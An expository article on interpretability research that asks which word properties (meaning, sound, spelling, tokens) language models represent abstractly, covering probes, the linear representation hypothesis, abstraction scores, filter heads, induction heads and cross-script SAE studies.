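# Which properties language models represent abstractly and which stay tied to surface form

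## What does it mean to represent a property abstractly?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. At every layer of the network, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each piece of text. These vectors carry a lot of information about words, including their meaning, sound and letters. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, want to know what form this information takes. A representation is abstract if the model encodes a property, such as "this is about a vehicle", in the same way in a poem, a contract and a French timetable. It is tied to surface form if the encoding differs from one sort of text to the next, so that a detector built on contracts would miss poems about vehicles. Surface form means the wording, spelling, script, punctuation and layout of a text, as distinct from what it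 says.

The difference matters in practice. A developer who trains a deception detector on a few thousand examples and then relies on it for text that looks nothing like them is assuming that the model represents deception abstractly.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes the sentence "She rowed the boat home", a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces of text that the model handles as single units. A common word like "boat" usually becomes one token, while a rare or misspelt word usually becomes several. The model receives a number for each token, its position in a vocabulary of many thousands, rather than its letters. The numbers for "boat" and "boats" have no more in common than those for any other two tokens.

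The model looks the number up in a table and gets the token embedding, a vector that is the same wherever that token appears. The model's layers, often several dozen of them, each add something to the vector at each token position, so earlier contributions persist while later layers modify the total. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) calls this running total by its standard name, the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Unlike the embedding, the hidden state depends on context, so after some layers the vector at "boat" may well contain information about the rowing.

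Attention heads bring in context by moving information from some token positions to others. A head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with vectors from the positions it can draw on, the keys, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best. Two separate weight matrices in each head determine which part of a hidden state it passes on, so a head can transmit a word's meaning and drop its spelling, or do the reverse. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) distinguishes "concept induction heads", which copy the meanings of words from earlier in the text, from "token induction heads", which copy the literal tokens.

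### Four kinds of property

Feucht and colleagues use "boat" as an example of how much information a model might hold about one word. A boat is a vehicle, floats, and generally carries people. The word is also lowercase, starts with b, and rhymes with "coat". One can add to their list that it is a single token.

Semantic properties concern meaning, such as being a vehicle or being the opposite of "hot". Phonological properties concern sound, such as rhyme, syllable count, or beginning with a vowel sound. Orthographic properties concern spelling, such as starting with b or having seven letters. Token-level properties concern the tokens themselves, such as which token this is, whether a word is a single token, or where the tokenizer split it.

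In English, words that sound alike are often spelled alike. "Boat" and "coat" rhyme and share their last three letters, so an experiment built on such pairs cannot separate sound from spelling. Better pairs are "boat" and "note", which rhyme but end in different letters, and "cough" and "dough", which end in the same letters but don't rhyme. "Boat" and "ship" are close in meaning but share no letters. The difference between spelling and tokens is the easiest to overlook. "Boat", "boat" and "boat" with a space in front look like the same word to a reader, but many tokenizers assign them three different tokens, so the model starts from three different embeddings.

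### Decodable, linearly decodable, abstract, reusable

The claim that a model "encodes" or "represents" a property can mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the model's vectors. The usual procedure is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the frozen model's hidden states on many inputs. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on examples outside its training set, compared with a sensible baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that this baseline is often higher than one would guess, because probes can extract a fair amount even from a network with random weights. A more basic problem is that a flexible enough probe can act as a lookup table as long as a hidden state still identifies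 its token. It can learn that this vector is "boat" and that "boat" has four letters, even if the model has nothing we would call a representation of length.

A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe can recover it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. For a property that comes in degrees, the total itself is the estimate. A linear probe is much less able than a more complex one to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. But with 4,000 dimensions it can still fit almost any labelling of 4,000 words, so accuracy on new words matters, as do the controls that researchers have devised against memorising. The model's own components also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so they can read a linearly decodable property in a single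 step.

An abstract representation encodes the property along nearly the same direction in every context and surface form. A linear probe can detect a property even when it isn't represented this way. If the vectors for a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle are random points in a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can still separate the squares from the circles because the space has so many dimensions. But a boundary learned from the red pair will classify the blue pair no better than chance.

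This use of "abstract" comes from neuroscience. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, 289 neurons in one and 262 in the other. A visual cue instructed the animal either to repeat its previous choice or to switch. In one monkey, a linear decoder could read the rule (repeat or switch) while the cue was on the screen, but a decoder trained on the rule in some task conditions did no better than chance in the rest. Decoding of the cue's shape did transfer across conditions. In the other monkey, the rule transferred and the shape did not. Both monkeys performed the task equally well, so their performance did not reveal which property each represented abstractly. Evidence of abstraction therefore comes from training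 a probe in one context and testing it in another. Testing on held-out examples from the same mixture of contexts is not enough. "Abstract" is also always relative to the contexts tested, since a representation of "vehicle" might transfer from poems to contracts but fail on Cyrillic text.

The strongest claim about the model itself is that a representation is reusable, meaning that one can take it from one prompt, put it into another, and see the same effect on the model's behaviour. Showing this requires intervening on the representation, because a probe is not part of the model's computation. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, since a property can correlate with the model's vectors without playing any part in its predictions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make the same distinction between forming a representation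 (from input to vector) and using it (from vector to output), and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

One such intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "A word that rhymes with boat is" and saves the hidden state at "boat". The researcher then runs the model on "A word that rhymes with tree is", replacing the hidden state at "tree" with the saved one. If the model now produces "coat", the saved vector caused the change. The result does not show which property in the vector was responsible, because a hidden state carries meaning, spelling and token identity together. Narrower versions replace only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace. Testing for reuse requires two prompts that set different tasks, for instance by patching a vector from a rhyming prompt into a translation request.

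Steering is the other common intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden state, usually one that represents a concept, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. A successful experiment shows that the direction can drive behaviour. It doesn't quite show that the model ordinarily uses the direction this way, since adding a large enough vector may have effects that no natural input would.

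The four claims can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest, with each implying the ones before it. An abstract representation is linearly decodable as long as the noise is not too great, but a representation could be reusable without being linear. Patching copies the whole vector, so it also transfers any property that the model encodes along a circle or another curve.

### The linear representation hypothesis

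Much of the work with probes and steering assumes that language models encode many human-interpretable concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it is true, how far a hidden state lies along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the state along that direction changes that strength.

A single vector can have components along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose vector would score high on directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak. The same direction can be used both to measure a concept and to steer the model. If v is a concept's direction, with length 1, and c is how far the hidden state lies along it, then adding (c′ − c)·v to the state changes the reading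 from c to c′. When concept directions are nearly at right angles to each other, this changes the reading for any other concept only slightly.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each of those strengths. They prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most k features are active in any one text, the number of dimensions the model needs grows roughly in proportion to k when the decoder may be non-linear, and roughly as k², ignoring logarithmic factors, when it must be linear. In both cases the model can store vastly more features than it has dimensions, so it has room for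 many linear concepts, but representing a concept linearly does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover it.

The same paper shows why the direction that writes a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. If "cat" is at (1, 0) and "happy" is at (1, 1), a probe along (1, 0) responds to both. The probe that isolates "cat" is (1, −1), which gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". This probe is at 45 degrees to the vector for "cat", so an accurate probe is not necessarily a good steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects and transform differently when the coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

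Lee and colleagues make the more damaging objection that nothing could refute the hypothesis in its common form, which says that *some* features are linear, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They would tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. This seems right. By that standard, "Language models represent rhyme linearly" would not yet count as a claim, because it specifies only the feature.

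Someone has to choose a property before training a probe for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately while keeping most features at zero. People or other models then name the features by reading the texts that activate them most. These names are interpretations, so a feature labelled "vehicles" may respond to vehicles or to the style of motoring journalism.

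### The abstraction score

Between "the same direction everywhere" and "no shared direction" there are many degrees, and it helps to have a number. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, whose main subject is how abstraction develops during training, define one on the square-and-circle case. Average the vectors of all red squares, average those of all red circles, and subtract. The difference, u_red, is the shape direction among red items. Do the same for blue items to get u_blue. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two:

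α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

At α = 1 the directions coincide, which is equivalent to a formal definition of linearity in the literature on the hypothesis. At α = 0 they are at right angles. At α = −1 they point in opposite ways, so the direction that indicates a square among red items indicates a circle among blue ones. In a language example, "is a vehicle" would take the place of shape, and English or French the place of colour.

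What pulls α below 1 is quite specific. Any arrangement of the four averages is a sum of a common part, a part S that depends only on shape, a part that depends only on colour, and an interaction part I that depends on the combination. Subtracting circles from squares cancels the common part and the colour part. What remains is 2(S + I) among red items and 2(S − I) among blue ones, and if S and I are at right angles,

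α = (‖S‖² − ‖I‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖I‖²)

If the squared length of the interaction part is a third of that of the shape part, α = 0.5. The formula does not include the colour part. A model can therefore encode the language or layout of a text arbitrarily strongly and still represent its meaning perfectly abstractly, as long as the way it represents meaning does not change with the language or layout.

Such scores need careful interpretation because cosines depend on the choice of coordinates, a point that follows from Yao and colleagues' analysis. Stretching the space along some axis leaves parallel vectors parallel, so α = 1 stays the same, but the same stretch can turn 0.3 into 0.6. Intermediate scores are therefore comparable only when researchers measure them at the same place in the same model and process the vectors in the same way.

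Yang and colleagues also connect α to what a user of probes cares about, the error rate in a new context. Take the shape direction among red items as a probe and apply it to blue items. The error is about

Φ(−(‖u‖/2σ) · α)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u_blue, the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle. σ is the standard deviation of blue items around their own class average, measured along the probe's direction. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two blue averages sit at +‖u‖/2 and −‖u‖/2 from their midpoint along the blue shape direction. The red probe is at an angle to that direction and measures only a fraction α of the distance, so on its scale the averages sit at ±α‖u‖/2. The probe misclassifies an item when noise moves it across zero, and the formula gives the chance of that if the noise follows a bell curve.

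Suppose ‖u‖/2σ = 2, a fairly clean separation. The error is Φ(−2), about 2%, at α = 1. It rises to Φ(−1.8), about 4%, at α = 0.9 and to Φ(−0.6), about 27%, at α = 0.3. A modest tilt therefore adds little error, but a large one makes the probe unreliable. At α = 0 the error is 50%, and a negative α makes the probe worse than guessing. Wider separation partly offsets the tilt. With ‖u‖/2σ = 4, the error at α = 0.3 is about 12%. Good transfer therefore doesn't prove that α is high, because the classes may just be far apart.

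The formula can also underestimate the error, because it measures blue items from the midpoint of the blue averages, which assumes that someone has reset the threshold for the new context. A detector normally keeps its old threshold, so the colour part can cause errors even though it doesn't affect α. Suppose α = 1 and ‖u‖/2σ = 2, but the change from red to blue also shifts every vector by 2σ along the probe's direction. One of the two blue classes is now centred on the old threshold, so half of its members are misclassified. The overall error rises from 2% to about 25%, even though the direction has carried over perfectly.

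## Do meaning and sound use the same mechanism?

A language model can find the fruit in a list of objects or the word that rhymes with "glue" in a list of words. A programmer would write both as calls to one filter function, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet the condition. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for conditions about meaning. A small set of attention heads, called filter heads, encodes the condition in a form that can be extracted from one prompt and applied to another. The same heads contribute almost nothing when the condition is a rhyme.

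### Moving a question between prompts

Take a prompt that lists "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance", asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". The model predicts its answer at the final colon, so attention heads have to bring information about the cherry there. The query q comes from the hidden state at the colon, and the key kᵢ of each earlier token from its hidden state hᵢ. Leaving aside scaling and the adjustment for position, the score for how well they match is

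q · kᵢ, with kᵢ = hᵢ W_K

where W_K is a matrix of weights that belongs to the head. In head 19 of layer 35, the attention at the colon goes mainly to the one fruit in the list.

That pattern alone proves little, because the head might simply follow an answer that earlier layers had already worked out. The test is to move the query:

1. Run the model on the fruit prompt and save the head's query at the colon.
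2. Run it on another prompt, which lists "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone" and asks for the vehicle. The head now attends to "Scooter".
3. Run the vehicle prompt again, but replace the head's query with the saved one. The keys still come from the new list.

In the third run the head's attention shifts from "Scooter" to "Peach", a word that never occurred in the fruit prompt.

Patching one head usually isn't enough to change the model's answer, because other heads still carry the original question and can undo the effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a set of heads that work together. They gave every head in the model a switch that, when on, replaces the head's query with the one from the source prompt. An optimiser then adjusted all the switches on 1,024 examples about object categories to raise the model's score for the target (the peach), lower the scores of the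 other items, and leave as few switches on as possible. It selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total, most of them in the middle of the model's 80 layers. Taken together, these heads attend to the items that meet the condition, even though where heads attend was not part of the optimiser's objective.

The causality score measures how well such a set works. The experimenter patches all 79 heads at once and checks which item of the new list the model now ranks highest. A trial scores 1 if that item is the target, meaning the item in the new list that answers the source question, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over 512 trials. The source answer, the normal answer to the new prompt and the target are always three different words, so copying "Cherry" from the source prompt scores 0. The baseline is zero rather than one in five, because a patch with no effect leaves the model with its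 usual answer. Randomly chosen heads scored 0.00.

Sen Sharma and colleagues average the saved query over versions of the prompt that put the source answer in different places, because the query also carries some information about the answer's position in the list. Averaging raises the score by 7 to 10 points. They also patch the token before the colon, in case the model starts filtering early. Without that patch, the score for object categories falls from 0.863 to 0.819.

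The query might hold only "cherry" rather than "is a fruit", since "cherry" would also match a peach better than a scooter. To test this, the experimenters took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list had none. The score stayed at 0.80.

### Fruit, actors and rhymes

The optimiser searched for heads using only object categories. The scores of interest come from using the same heads, without further search, on other kinds of conditions. Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma-27B, a Google model, using heads found in that model by the same method. For some conditions, they also added a one-line reminder before the list, telling the model to recall the relevant facts.

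| Condition | Llama-70B | Llama-70B, with reminder | Gemma-27B | Gemma-27B, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Profession | 0.836 | – | 0.770 | – |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | – | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Professions do almost as well as objects, although picking the actor out of Neymar, Hillary Clinton and Clint Eastwood is a very different task from picking out a fruit. Landmarks and nationalities do worse, and the effect of the reminder suggests that the hidden states sometimes lack the needed information. A query can only match what is already in each item's hidden state, and the model doesn't always represent that Jet Li is from China when given his name alone.

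A further experiment supports the view that the query carries the condition and the keys carry the properties of the items. After patching the query, Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the target and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of trials.

Rhyme scores 0.041, or about 21 trials in 512. The scores include only prompts that Llama-70B answers correctly, so an inability to rhyme doesn't explain the low result. Spelling doesn't explain it either, because "glue" and its rhyme "blue" in the sample prompt share their last three letters, and even a head that matched spelling could have helped. Plots of the heads' attention show a similar failure on prompts about counting letters and alphabetical order.

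Llama-70B could represent rhyme as abstractly as meaning and still score 0.041, because the search picked these 79 heads for moving object categories, and rhyme appeared only in the test. The model may have another set of heads for rhyme, with equally portable queries. This is a real possibility because a much smaller Llama model has an attention head that carries rhyme information. To check, researchers could run the search again on rhyming prompts, see whether it finds a set with a high score, and then try that set on fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues write only that non-semantic filtering "may rely on different computational mechanisms".

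The score also doesn't show whether the match fails because the query may not carry "rhymes with glue" or because the keys may not carry the sound of each item. The rhyme condition differs slightly from the others, since "fruit" names the category, whereas the model has to work out the sound of "glue" before it can compare anything with it. The reminder barely helps in Gemma-27B, but the score is so low that it is hard to conclude much from the change.

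The experiment does show, more narrowly, that neither model has one general filter that accepts any condition. The heads that filter for fruit, actors and landmarks don't filter for rhyme.

### How far the condition carries

When the saved query concerns meaning, it depends very little on surface form. In Gemma-27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and all 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85. A query from an English prompt scored slightly higher in a Thai prompt (0.852) than in another English prompt (0.824). Changing the list from a single line to bullet points also made almost no difference. Such a query is a reusable representation in the sense defined earlier.

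It also carries over to some but not all other tasks. Besides selecting one item, the dataset's tasks include giving the letter of a multiple-choice option, finding the first or last item of a kind, counting the items of a kind, and checking whether the list contains any. In Llama-70B, heads found on one of the selection tasks mostly work on the others, with scores of 0.70 or more. They fail at counting, but heads found on counting partly work for selection. This would make sense if counting used the same filter plus some additional mechanism. When the task is to check whether the list contains any items of a kind, even heads found on that task score poorly.

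Tasks can share attention heads without sharing the vectors inside them. A query vector from "What is the last animal?" transfers badly to other tasks, although the heads do well within that task. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that the query entangles "last" with "animal".

When the experimenters blocked the filter heads from carrying any information from the list to the end of the prompt, accuracy at picking one item fell from 100% to 22.5%, and accuracy on multiple choice fell to 0.4%. Blocking the same number of random heads barely changed accuracy. With the filter heads blocked, counting still kept 90% of its accuracy and "is there any?" questions kept almost 99%, so the model must have other ways of doing those tasks.

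Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" makes the model pick out an item that is either a fruit or a vehicle, with a score of 0.65. We would expect this if conditions correspond to directions in the space of queries.

### When the question comes first

All of these results come from prompts that put the question after the list. If the question comes before the list, patching the queries almost stops working. In Gemma-27B, the score is 0.055 when both prompts put the question first. The models are equally accurate with either order, and Llama-70B gets 99.3% of object questions right in both.

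This seems to happen because the model processes text from left to right. If the list comes before the question, the criterion isn't available while the model processes the items, so it has to filter them at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store a flag in that item's hidden state. At the final colon, it then only has to find the flag. Programmers call these two strategies lazy and eager evaluation.

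To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues erased the marks by replacing the hidden states of every item in the list with states for the same words from a neutral text. Llama-70B's accuracy dropped to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also forged a mark by taking the states for "Monkey" from a prompt that asked for an animal and putting them into a prompt that asked for something else, where they made sure no other item had a mark. In a second patch, they replaced the states at the end of this prompt with those from a third question. When they made the second patch in the early layers, the model chose "Monkey", even though it answered neither the prompt's question nor the third one. The forged mark had hardly any effect in prompts with the question last.

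In Gemma-27B, a query from a question-last prompt still scores 0.412 when patched into a question-first prompt, so some of the filtering mechanism remains active alongside the marks even when the question comes first.

I think this is the paper's most instructive result for anyone generalising about representations. A researcher who wrote every prompt with the question first would have found no portable representation of "is a fruit" and might well have reported that there isn't one. The rhyme score also comes from a single layout, so it may have the same limitation.

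### A probe that nobody trained

A saved query can also serve as a linear probe. Once q is fixed, the score of token i is

q · (hᵢ W_K) = hᵢ · w, with w = W_K qᵀ

The weights w come from the mechanism the model already uses to answer a question, so the method needs no labelled examples. Sen Sharma and colleagues demonstrate this by splitting a text into lines, adding the question "Which of the above statements are false?", and recording where the filter heads attend. In a short biography of Carl Sagan, the heads attend to the end of the sentence that falsely credits him with a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*. In product reviews, a similar question makes them attend to the negative sentences.

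These are illustrations, and a developer would want error rates on many kinds of text before relying on such a probe. The probe also inherits the model's mistakes, since there is no reason to expect the heads to identify a false sentence that the model represents as true.

### Two routes for copying a word

Filter heads choose among words, while other heads copy them. The separation between meaning and form is easier to see in the copying heads, because experimenters have used matching tests to look for heads that copy meaning and heads that copy exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds, which are the concept and token induction heads mentioned earlier.

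Suppose a model is about to repeat the word "waxwing", which the tokenizer cuts into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time will make "w" more likely, while one that copies the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax", the token after next. Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a run of random tokens leads up to a word and then occurs again. They saved each head's output just before the word's second appearance and patched it into a prompt without the earlier occurrence. A head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of the word's second token, averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. For the token copying score, they used random tokens in place of words and measured the rise for the next token.

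Individual heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the runner-up. But most heads with high concept scores don't have high token scores, and the two kinds of head attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where the hidden state can contain information about the whole word.

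Feucht and colleagues gave the model lists of ten words to translate, copy, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. They removed either the concept heads or the token heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but did not damage the tasks about meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since it can use either set of heads to copy them.

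With 32 token heads removed, the model begins to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence about rereading "my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7b wrote "my comments on his lines" and moved several phrases around. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

The information that concept heads pass on doesn't depend on the language either. When the experimenters patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching the function vector heads instead changes the output language but not the word's meaning.

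The separation is less clean in some models than in others. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also makes the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads makes the model worse at copying nonsense. Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast is weaker for single-token words, because copying the next token is then nearly the same task as copying the word.

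Wording can affect copying heads even when the meaning stays the same. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines how the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7b respond to sentences that list a country twice. The heads attend most strongly to the repeated item when the alternatives appear in the same order as before.

Concept heads and filter heads are also different. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared 79 of each in Llama-70B and found one head in common. Concept heads scored only 0.080 on the fruit test, and removing them left accuracy at 98.2%. Meaning doesn't have a single mechanism either, since copying a word's meaning and checking whether it meets a condition depend on largely separate heads. A low score for rhyme on one of these sets of heads is therefore weaker evidence about sound in general.

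### Concept and token lenses

If concept heads pass on meaning and token heads pass on form, their weights should indicate where in a hidden state each kind of information lies. Feucht and colleagues built on this in their later work on vector arithmetic. The two weight matrices that determine what a head passes on are its value matrix V and its output matrix O, which act one after the other as the product OV. Summing these products over the 80 strongest concept heads gives one large matrix, the concept lens:

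L = Σ O V

Multiplying any hidden state by L gives roughly what those heads would extract from it. The 80 strongest token heads give a token lens in the same way.

To test whether the lenses isolate anything, Feucht and colleagues used a classic test from research on word vectors. They ran Llama-2-7b on short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", took the hidden state at the last token, and applied the lens. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest vector among all the words in the task. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with raw hidden states. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself does when prompted with five worked examples. A lens made from all the attention heads did worse, so the gain comes from the choice of heads.

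The abstraction score helps explain the gain. For the sum to land exactly on Beijing, Athens − Greece must equal Beijing − China, which means that α must be 1 and the two differences must have the same length. In the raw hidden states, the difference between "Athens" and "Greece" includes the relation between a capital and its country, but also differences in spelling and tokens that have no counterpart in "Beijing" and "China". The concept lens suppresses much of this surface information. A relation that looks only loosely abstract in the full hidden state can therefore look nearly perfectly abstract in the part that certain heads read.

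The token lens does better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Accuracy is lower than one might expect for such a simple task, and the wrong answers are often one of the words in the sum. Plurals change both meaning and spelling, and both lenses can turn "cow" into "cows". Only the token lens can turn "search" into "searches", where the ending mostly marks agreement with the subject. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beats the one made from all the heads.

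Some failures follow from the arithmetic. Opposites are symmetric, so the test would require possible − impossible = impossible − possible, which holds only if the two vectors are identical. Similarly, when many words share one answer, as "remember" and "rabbit" share the first letter R, adding the same vector to each word can give that answer only if the words' vectors are identical. A low score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

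The lenses seem to pick out fairly small parts of the hidden state. The full matrices use all 4,096 dimensions, but Feucht and colleagues cut them to their 256 strongest components without losing accuracy on the main tasks.

None of the tasks tests sound. A rhyming task would have the same problem as opposites, because if "boat" rhymes with "coat", then "coat" rhymes with "boat". A fair test would need a one-way change of sound, such as adding the same final consonant to each word, with spellings varied enough that the token lens couldn't succeed on letters alone.

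## Does meaning survive a change of script, language or question format?

In Gemma-27B, filter heads can carry the condition "is a fruit" from an English prompt to a Thai one with almost no loss. This fits the idea that models represent meaning abstractly and tie other properties to surface form. But translating from English to Thai changes the words, grammar and script at once, so the result can't separate the effects of each change. Researchers have also varied script and question format separately, and meaning survives some of these changes better than others.

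### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The word for water is "voda" in Latin and "вода" in Cyrillic, and a simple table of letters converts text between the scripts without changing the words. The two versions have almost nothing in common as input to a language model, because the tokenizer splits them into different tokens with unrelated embeddings.

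Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian to test whether SAE features depend on script. Karne wrote out 30 groups of three short sentences (an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence), each in English and in both Serbian scripts, and ran them through five Gemma 3 models. For each sentence, Karne took the hidden state at the last token and listed which of 65,536 SAE features were active there. Karne then measured the overlap between two sentences with Jaccard similarity, the number of features active for both divided by the number active for at least one. The table gives the results for Serbian, averaged over layers and the two scripts.

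| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

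Averaged over all five models, a sentence's active features have an overlap of 0.58 with those of the same sentence in the other script, and 0.54 with those of a paraphrase in the same script. Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than changing the wording, but this is true only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. In the smallest model, changing the script disturbs the features more than paraphrasing does, and almost as much as substituting an unrelated sentence in the same script (overlaps of 0.50 and 0.48). In the 27B model, the same sentence in the two scripts shares nearly 80% of its active features, assuming that each version activates about the same number.

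If a model had features that were active in every Cyrillic sentence and in no Latin one, unrelated sentences would overlap more when they were in the same script. The bottom two rows show that they do in the 270M model, by about 0.06, but that the difference has disappeared by 27B.

In the two largest models, an original sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other have more than twice the overlap of unrelated sentences. Karne treats this as evidence against the possibility that the models learned to match the scripts from web pages that publish the same text in both, since such pages would rarely pair an original with a paraphrase.

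Thirty groups is a small sample. Reading only the last token may favour the change of script over paraphrase, because the converted sentence ends in the same word as the original and a paraphrase may not. Karne also made no interventions, so the overlap doesn't show whether the model uses the shared features in the same way.

### Features that mark a language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They looked for units that belong to a particular language, where a unit is either an SAE feature or a neuron, a single number inside one of the model's layers. For each unit, they measured how often it is active in each language k and scaled these frequencies to add up to 1, which gives the shares pₖ. The entropy of the shares is

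H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and it is low when a unit is active mostly in one language. The selected neurons are the 1% with the lowest entropy among those that are active often enough. An SAE feature also had to be active in at least 98% of the example sentences of some language.

Verma and colleagues then converted Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and other languages into Latin letters with an automatic tool and selected the units again. A unit that represented Hindi regardless of script would appear in both selections, but few units did. In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the Jaccard overlap between the native and romanised selections was mostly below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from the romanised text replaced many of the units. The overlap was higher in a larger model, at about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B against 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B,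 but shuffling the words of each sentence left a much higher overlap of about 0.60. The units evidently depend much more on which tokens occur than on their order.

One possible explanation is that the models can't read romanised text. To test this, Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English and scored the results by their similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian and 0.75 on Cyrillic, so it understood both. It scored 0.42 on romanised Hindi and 0.72 on Hindi in its native script, and for Japanese the scores were 0.14 and 0.67. They conclude that the scores rule out this explanation. That seems right for Russian but hardly for Japanese.

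The units affect what the model writes. When the experimenters set the neurons specific to native-script Hindi in Llama-3.2-1B to their average values on English text, the model often switched from Hindi to fluent English. When they instead set to zero the neurons that stay selected after the words are shuffled, the model mixed scripts within single words, such as a name that started with a Devanagari letter and continued in Latin letters.

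Verma and colleagues conclude from their interventions that units stable under surface changes matter most for generation. In the Llama models, this fits the shuffling experiments better than the script experiments. In the script experiments, replacing the neurons common to both scripts changed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by only about 5%, while replacing neurons specific to one script had large effects.

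The paper also reports that "phonology" becomes decodable in the deepest layers of Llama-3.2-1B, but it uses the word differently from the rhyming experiments. Its probes predict traits of a language's sound system from a unit's average activity on text in that language. The labels come from lang2vec, a database that describes whole languages. A model could do well on this test without any information about whether "boat" rhymes with "note".

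### How far the two results conflict

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different units. Karne counts every feature active in a given sentence. Verma and colleagues keep only units that are selective for a particular language and, among SAE features, only those active in nearly all of that language's sentences. A feature that is active in 98% of Hindi sentences, whether they concern floods or football, can't indicate that a sentence is about floods.

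Suppose a sentence activates 100 features: 10 mark its language and script, and 90 concern everything else. If a change of script replaced the 10 and kept the 90, Verma and colleagues would find no overlap, while Karne would find an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. The abstraction score makes the same distinction, since it leaves out whatever depends on the script alone.

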